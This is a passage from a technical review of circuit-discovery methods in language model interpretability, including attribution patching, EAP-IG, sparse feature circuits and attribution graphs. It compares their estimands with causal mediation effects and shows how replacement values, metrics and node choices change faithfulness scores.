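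This moves the component up the ranking, but the 0.53 estimates an average of absolute path-specific effects, each with a different layer blocked, rather than the net effect of 1. That is enough for Kramár and colleagues, who want to choose components for exact patching afterwards. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to occur only on particular prompt pairs.

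The other problem is saturated attention. A head turns its scores for earlier positions into weights that sum to 1. When nearly all the weight is on one position, a small change to the query or a key barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But a corrupted query may still move the attention to a different position. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each corrupted query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

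For edges, Kramár and colleagues define the target as exact edge patching in the clean run. They keep the attention correction and add a similar one for MLPs, but leave out GradDrop. Scoring the edges out of a receiver separately can already reveal routes that cancel, and GradDrop would add considerable computation.

They tested the component methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations tested, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. On the indirect-object task, however, AtP\* agreed noticeably less well with denoising than with noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. This may be partly because its gradients come from the clean run, where the bypass is in the state that noising uses.

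### Edges between sparse features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use smaller nodes than heads and MLPs. They train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, plus an error term. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a plural subject. Each feature and each error term becomes a node.

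A node's score estimates its noising effect. Marks and colleagues also use integrated gradients, in ten steps, but they blend the node's own activation and leave the rest of the run clean. With enough steps, this recovers the noising effect exactly. For M in the small network, the slope stays at 1 + A = 2, so the score is 4, while blending the inputs gives 3. The two methods called "integrated gradients" therefore have different estimands. Blending the node's activation estimates the total indirect effect, while blending the inputs estimates, in this network, a value halfway between the total and pure indirect effects.

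For an edge between neighbouring nodes u and d, the score is the product of the gradient of the output with respect to d, the gradient of d with respect to u, and the change in u between the prompts. It estimates how much the output would change if d took the value it would have with only u corrupted, and everything after d responded to that new value.

For an edge from the residual stream in one layer to the residual stream in the next, the gradient includes routes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, so Marks and colleagues subtract the product of gradients along each of those routes. If A and Y in the small network stand for the two states of the stream and M for the node in between, the full slope from A to Y in the clean run is 7 and the part through M is 2 × 2 = 4. Subtracting leaves 3, the total direct effect. With exact patches, which measure finite changes instead of slopes,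 the same subtraction would give 5 − 4 = 1, the pure direct effect.

On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is good evidence for the choice of nodes, but it doesn't test the edge scores, because Marks and colleagues removed whole nodes.

### Making direct effects linear

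Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, change the model so that a gradient gives the direct effect exactly. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that approximates the MLPs' outputs. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with it and add back its error. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. The resulting model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

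An attribution graph shows the features active in this model and the edges between them. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the slope of t's input with respect to aₛ along routes that pass through no other feature. Freezing makes all these routes linear, so the slope is the same everywhere. The estimand is the amount by which t's input would fall if s were set to zero while the other features stayed fixed. This is a controlled direct effect, and it does not depend on the level at which one holds the other features, so the distinction between pure and total effects disappears. The edges into a feature add up to its input. Effects along several edges in a row can still interact, because each feature applies a nonlinear threshold to its input.

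These edges compare a feature with zero and measure the effect on the input to the next feature, whereas edge patching compares the feature with its value on a second prompt and measures the change in the final answer. Only edges that end at the output measure an effect on the logits themselves.

Freezing attention also determines which edge an interaction is assigned to. Suppose the product A·M in the small network represents an attention head, where A sets how strongly the head reads and M is what it reads. Freezing the attention in the product at its clean value, A = 1, turns Y = A + M + A·M into Y = A + 2M. The edge from M now has a weight of 4 and the edge from A has a weight of 1. These add up to 5, but the whole interaction is assigned to M, even though A directs the attention.

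Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give an example. An 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced the letters to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but showed almost no influence from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly by influencing where the model attends.

The graph's arithmetic is exact for the modified model, so the main uncertainty is how closely that model matches the original. Without the prompt-specific corrections, the modified model with the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the original model, the results generally agreed with their graphs in direction and pattern, with some exceptions.

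### How accurate the edge scores are

Early tests compared the methods with circuits found by hand. Syed and colleagues used three tasks, which were indirect-object identification, greater-than, and completing Python documentation. On two of the three, EAP was better than ACDC at distinguishing the manual circuit's edges from other edges. On the documentation task, however, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching scores and overstated the effects by a factor of about two. Some of the largest errors involved edges from the embeddings. Applying ACDC to the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone, so a rough first selection can be useful even when the individual scores are inaccurate.

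Agreement with a manual circuit is a weak test, partly because manual circuits are imperfect. Hanna and colleagues instead measured faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside the circuit:

Faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Faithfulness is Pearl's path-specific effect for the circuit, with the corrupted prompt as the reference, divided by the total effect. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in the manual indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

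On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits:

- **Indirect objects:** exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference.
- **Gender bias:** both gradient methods exceeded 0.8 but did worse than exact patching for circuits of up to 500 edges.
- **Greater-than:** EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits.
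- **Countries from capitals:** EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** EAP found no faithful circuit below 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.
- **Word categories, such as diamonds and gems:** EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, when EAP's was about halfway there.

EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, always more strongly than EAP's. But EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG did better mainly among roughly the top 50. EAP-IG's advantage therefore did not come from consistently smaller errors.

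Hanna and colleagues treat exact patching in the clean run as the target for both methods, but some of EAP-IG's apparent error may arise because it estimates a different quantity. In the small network, EAP matches that target for M → Y exactly, while EAP-IG misses it by 1 even when computed without numerical error. Averaging may also suit the faithfulness test. A circuit that keeps 1–2% of the edges leaves most of each edge's bypass corrupted, so the clean-run gradient is taken at a state the circuit is no longer in.

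Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which supports this explanation. It averages only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts. In the small network, this gives 3 and 2, the same as the full average. On the six tasks, EAP-IG outperformed it only on subject–verb agreement. Much of the benefit may come from including the corrupted state, although the test does not separate this from the benefit of avoiding flat gradients.

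In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split each activation into a part that comes from the chosen source and a remainder, then carry both parts through the network without using gradients. On Syed and colleagues' three tasks, the method ranked attention heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit scores above a randomly chosen head outside it. The method takes seconds, where ACDC often takes hours. EAP was about as fast but slightly less accurate on two tasks.

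The decomposition needs a rule for products that combine the two parts, although Hsu and colleagues describe it as free of approximation. Their rule assigns these products to the remainder. In the small network, it would give M a value of 2, the same as M's pure indirect effect.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. Its circuit track measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. This track scores whole circuits, so a method can do well even if its estimate for a given edge is far from the patching effect.

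*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. Filtering can improve the average circuit, but it may discard a component that matters a lot on some prompts and works against the answer on others. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify a similar problem within a prompt, because existing methods treat a circuit as the same at every token position.

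Both EAP and EAP-IG remain in use. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies them to anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, after checking that its metric tracks the behaviour. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching to study interactions because they wanted to examine the effects themselves rather than an approximation. Exact patching of every edge in both directions would take about 65,000 runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 small.

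Gradients from the two prompts could narrow that search. For M → Y, the clean-run score minus the corrupted-run score is 4 − 2 = 2, which is the mediated interaction. But the same subtraction gives 7 − 3 = 4 for X → A, which has no bypass and therefore no interaction. A large difference can come from curvature in the edge's own signal, so it would identify candidates for exact patching but wouldn't show that they interact with anything.

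## Replacement values, metrics and graphs that change the quantity

Two researchers who patch the same head in the same direction, with no gradient approximation, can still measure different quantities if they insert different replacement values, score or average the change in the output differently, or divide the model into different nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven well-known interpretability papers and found that no two were the same.

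### What to put in a component's place

Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change in the output when a mediator moves from its natural value to some other value. This other value can be the mediator's value on a second prompt, its average over many prompts, or a constant, usually zero. All three choices give an effect that fits this definition, but its size can differ greatly between them.

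In a real model, part of a component's output is the same on every prompt. To include this in the small network, let M = 2A + 3, and keep A = X and Y = A + M + A·M. M is now 5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, and Y is 11 and 3, so the total effect is 8. Replacing M in the clean run gives:

| Replacement | M | Y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 3 | 7 | 4 |
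| Zero | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean over both prompts | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Value from either prompt, at random | 3 or 5 | 7 or 11 | 2 on average |

Only the first loss is the total indirect effect. Replacing M with zero also removes the constant 3, so that loss exceeds the total effect. The mean and the random value give the same result because Y is linear in M when A is fixed. If instead Y = M² and M is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, a random replacement never changes Y, but replacing M with its mean, 0, which no prompt produces, lowers Y from 1 to 0.

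Setting the mediator to a constant m resembles a controlled effect, but the controlled direct effect compares two runs with M at m, one on each input. Subtracting it from the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the portion eliminated:

Total effect − CDE(m) = [Y(x) − Y(x, m)] − [Y(x*) − Y(x*, m)]

With m = 0, this is 10 − 3 = 7. A zero-ablation score is only the first bracketed term, and even the full expression is not an indirect effect. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that the portion eliminated also depends on interaction between the cause and the mediator, so it can be nonzero even when the cause does not affect the mediator. For example, if M were 3 on every prompt, it would carry no information about the input, but setting it to zero would still lower the clean output from 7 to 1, and the portion eliminated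 would be 6 − 3 = 3.

Mean ablation avoids this problem for a component that never varies. But a component can have the same output on x and x* and still differ from the average, for example if it responds to the sentence's template. Mean ablation then gives it a score even though it carries none of the difference between the two prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues add that mean ablation doesn't define a pure effect or a mediated interaction, because no input produces the inserted activation and so there is no second prompt on which to run the bypass.

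The replacement also determines which task a circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny Tracr transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses each token's position, which it reads directly from the input. The positions are the same in every prompt, so patching that edge from another prompt changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys information the head needs. Conmy and colleagues had tested search methods that patch from other prompts, but had treated the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer. After Miller and colleagues made the correct answer match the patching method and adapted the two node-based search methods to edges, which ACDC already used, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

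A similar difference appears in GPT-2 small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave it prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", with different numbers. On average, the model assigned a probability of 88.1% to another number coming next. When they replaced the outputs of all its heads with values from a prompt containing a different number, the probability stayed at 88.1%. When the values came from a prompt with random noise added to the number's embedding, it fell to 26.9%. The other prompt changed only which number the token was, but the noise also removed the information that it was a number.

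### Random draws in epidemiology

A third option is to take the replacement from a randomly chosen prompt. Epidemiologists use a similar substitution because natural effects require cross-world independence and because randomising the treatment cannot rule out a recanting witness.

In 2014 VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins defined substitutes for these effects. Let G(x) be a random draw from the values that M would take under x among people with the same background characteristics. The randomized interventional indirect effect is

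E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x, G(x*))]

The input stays at x in both terms, so this effect is a counterpart of the total indirect effect. Each person receives somebody else's mediator value, which breaks the link between a person's own M(x*) and their outcome. Researchers therefore need only the distribution of the mediator under each treatment and the outcomes at each mediator level. They can estimate these even with a recanting witness, provided they measure it and nothing else confounds the relationships.

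The approach remains in use. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses it because the exposure affects a variable that confounds the mediator and the outcome. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean panel data, uses it because cross-world independence is not credible. But the data omit likely confounders, such as disease severity, and redefining the effect does not remove the bias they cause.

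Miles objects that the randomized effect can be nonzero even when the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. Suppose half of a group of patients take aspirin only when treated, but aspirin doesn't affect their recovery. The other half take aspirin whether or not they are treated, and would not recover without it. The treatment changes aspirin use only in the patients whose recovery doesn't depend on aspirin, so it affects nobody's recovery through aspirin.

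Suppose each patient is instead assigned a random draw from the whole group's aspirin values. Under treatment, everyone takes aspirin, so every draw is 1 and the second half of the patients recover. Without treatment, only half the draws are 1, so only half of those patients recover. The randomized indirect effect is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, although the natural one is zero. Miles's counterexample has the same structure, and its randomized indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

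Drawing separately within each half would solve the problem if researchers could identify the halves from characteristics the treatment does not affect. Miles shows that drawing conditionally on a variable the treatment does affect does not always solve it. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that such complete separation between the two groups would be extremely unusual. Miles replies that even with some overlap, the randomized effect can be negative when every individual's indirect effect is zero or positive.

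A newer substitute, the recanting twin, uses fewer random draws. Suppose the treatment affects a variable Z, Z affects the mediator M, and both Z and M affect the outcome Y. Z is then a recanting witness for the separate paths Z → Y and Z → M → Y. The method puts the person's own Z into one of the equations for M and Y, and a random draw of Z, the twin, into the other. The resulting effect is zero whenever the path has no effect in anyone, so the method avoids Miles's objection. The effects of the four paths may not add up to the total effect, and a fifth term covers the difference.

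Recanting-twin effects avoid false positives, but they can differ from the natural effects in size, sign and ranking. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. They are equal if the outcome is linear in Z and M with no interaction between them, and they have the same sign if a path's effect has the same direction in everyone. In simulated populations with nonlinear effects that pointed in different directions for different people, the two disagreed in sign between 5% and 43% of the time and in the ranking of the paths between 15% and 56% of the time. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between Z's values with and without treatment, which cannot be estimated from any data on people.

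### Which parts apply to a network

The main reason for using random draws doesn't apply in a network. A patched run computes Y(x, M(x*)) directly, and researchers can see how Z's two values are related by running both prompts, so they don't need a recanting twin.

Miles's objection still applies. Suppose that on half the prompts, the corruption changes a head's output, but later layers don't use that output. On the other half, later layers use the head's output, but the corruption doesn't change it. Noising with matched prompts gives an effect of zero on every pair. Noising with values from randomly chosen corrupted prompts can lower the average output by 1/4, the same amount as in the aspirin example. Choosing replacement prompts with the same template and length as the clean prompt reduces the problem, much as drawing within groups of similar patients does.

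Whether a random patch counts as a randomized effect depends on what is treated as the cause. If the cause is the entire prompt, each patch gives the exact total indirect effect for that pair of prompts. If the cause is one feature, such as which name is repeated, the rest of the sentence corresponds to the patient, and a random prompt supplies a mediator value from another patient. The second view suits the indirect-object task, where matched prompts are easy to write. Ordinary web text has no obvious matched counterpart, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues drew the second passage at random in their study of induction.

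In 2013 Janzing and colleagues proposed a related measure for an arrow in a causal graph. They cut the arrow, give the receiver an independent random draw of the sender's value, and measure the change in the variables' joint distribution with the KL divergence. When they cut arrows from different variables, they draw each variable's value independently, which also removes any correlation between those values.

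Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid separate draws by giving all unimportant paths the same corrupted prompt. One reason is that paths can cancel. Suppose the output is x + f(x), where the component f erases what it reads, so f(x) = −x. With a single corrupted prompt x*, the output is x* − x* = 0, as it is on every ordinary input, and the test correctly shows that the two paths together do not matter. With two different corrupted prompts, the output is the difference between them, and the pair appears important. Another reason is that researchers can rewrite a node as a sum of several parts. If all the parts receive the same prompt, they add up to the value the node would have on that prompt, so rewriting an unimportant node cannot make it important.

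### Scoring and averaging the change

The definitions of direct and indirect effects work for any numerical output Y, so choosing a metric means choosing the outcome. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, "John" 10% and all other words 30%. One patch halves the odds of both names relative to the other words. The probability of "Mary" falls to 46%, but the logit difference between the names does not change. A head that determines whether a name comes next can therefore have a large effect on the probability of "Mary" and none on the logit difference. Another patch leaves both names alone and exchanges the probabilities of "the" and "a". This affects the KL divergence but not the logit difference or the probability of "Mary".

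Whether two parts of a model interact depends on the metric. Suppose only the two names are possible and the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run. Restoring a head adds 2 and restoring its bypass adds another 2, so the difference is −2 with either one restored and 0 in the clean run. The two don't interact on this scale, and the head's pure and total indirect effects are both 2. The probability of "Mary" is 1.8% in the corrupted run, 11.9% with either one restored and 50% in the clean run. Measured in probability, the head's pure indirect effect is 10.1 percentage points and its total indirect effect is 38.1, almost four times as large, so the head and its bypass interact strongly.

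The order of averaging matters as well. Suppose patching a component raises the score by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Absolute effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the effects across prompts and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while averaging their absolute values gives 1. The first measures how much the component shifts the score overall, and the second measures how much it typically changes the score on a prompt. Without further assumptions, a clinical trial can estimate only the first, but researchers can compute both in a network.

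Cancellation can be useful, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate with prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. The model may partly favor the animal whose name is more common in text, regardless of size. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, this preference helps on one question and hurts on the other, so averaging first removes its effect. But averaging first also hides real errors when a proposed circuit does too well on some prompts and too badly on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend metrics that don't let errors cancel, such as the average KL divergence. They note that the faithfulness measure Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit is a difference between averages and so can hide such errors.

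When a circuit's score is expressed as a percentage of the full model's, the result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

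A large baseline can also make a poor hypothesis look good. If the model is almost certain of the right token on the clean prompt, its loss there is close to 0, while its loss on the corrupted prompt might be 10. A circuit with a loss of 1 would then explain about 90% of the effect, although it gives the right token a probability of only 37%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing the circuit's loss with that of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on how common each answer is.

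### Dividing the model into nodes

A path is defined relative to a graph, and several graphs can describe the same network. Merging A and M into one node in the small network leaves a single path from input to output, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. The mediated interaction still exists, but it is now inside the merged node, where no patch can separate it.

Splitting an edge, by contrast, can introduce interaction. Researchers can treat a head's query, key and value inputs as one edge or three. Suppose a head multiplies its query by its value, and an earlier component A supplies both. Each is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. If A's connection to the head is a single edge, it has an effect of 1 in both directions of patching and no interaction. If the query and value connections are separate edges, each has a total effect of 1 and a pure effect of 0, so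 their combined effect is entirely interaction. An edge-based search could therefore find one important connection, two, or none, depending on the graph and the direction of patching.

Token positions raise the same issue, because a head that copies a name at the last position may do something unrelated at an earlier one. If the graph has one node for the head, a test has to keep or replace both functions together. Giving the head a separate node at each position allows a test to keep one function and replace the other, but it also creates many more paths.

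Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices mattered for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. The original test kept the circuit's heads at specified token positions and replaced the others with their average outputs on prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Changing one choice at a time gave the following results:

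- **Edges instead of nodes:** scores were substantially higher. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version matches the circuit's description most closely.
- **Values from single prompts instead of means:** scores were lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- **No distinction between token positions:** scores were consistently lower.
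- **More prompts in the mean:** scores rose steadily.
- **Order of the names:** scores were higher for sentences that began with the repeated name ("John and Mary … John") than for those that began with the other name ("Mary and John … John").

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Edge ablation also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that the circuit's description leaves out, so the higher scores suggest that some of those connections work against the right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if the original researchers had used other methods, they would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have chosen different edges. They recommend testing a circuit as it is specified, with edge ablation if it consists of edges and at particular positions if it names them. They see no single correct replacement value. Zero ablation suits a circuit that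 should include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one that should only choose between names.

In more recent work, some replacement choices changed the results much more than others. In the greater-than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between early MLPs using both means and values from individual prompts as replacements. The sign was the same for all six pairs, and the two methods differed by at most about 0.05, compared with interactions of up to 0.43. The choice of corrupted prompt mattered far more in the indirect-object task. With three unrelated names, noising ranked head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect repetition, second among 144 heads. With the two names swapped instead, neither that head nor the three other induction heads ranked in the top 26. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so heads that only detect repetition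 may have much the same output on it as on the original.

### Procedures and the effects they match

In the table, the reference input is the input the patched run starts on. The pure and total effects are for a change from x* to x. For the gradient methods, the entries in the last two columns come from the small network in its original form.

| Procedure | Reference input | What is held fixed | Replacement value | Matching effect | Interaction |
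|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising a component | x* | Bypass at x* | M(x) | Pure indirect effect | Left out |
| Noising a component | x | Bypass at x | M(x*) | Total indirect effect | Included |
| Mean or zero ablation | x | Bypass at x | Constant m | First bracket of the portion eliminated | Included, but measured from m |
| Same constant in both runs | x and x* | M at m | Constant m | Controlled direct effect | Depends on m |
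| Patching from a random prompt | x | Bypass at x | M from the random prompt | Resembles a randomized interventional indirect effect | Included, averaged over draws |
| Path patching, one receiver | x | Other heads between sender and receiver, at x | Sender's output under x* | Path-specific effect with x as reference | Included |
| Edge patching | x | All other components between sender and receiver, at x | Sender's output under x* | Effect of all paths through the edge, with x as reference | Included |
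| Edge attribution, clean gradient | x | As in edge patching | As in edge patching, to first order | Approximates edge patching | Included, without curvature in the edge's own signal |
| Edge attribution, averaged gradients | Blends of x* and x | No single state | Same change, with an average slope | Halfway between pure and total effects | Half included |
| Testing a set of paths | x | Chosen paths at x | x* on all other paths | Path-specific effect of the other paths, or a path intervention | Counted as unexplained |
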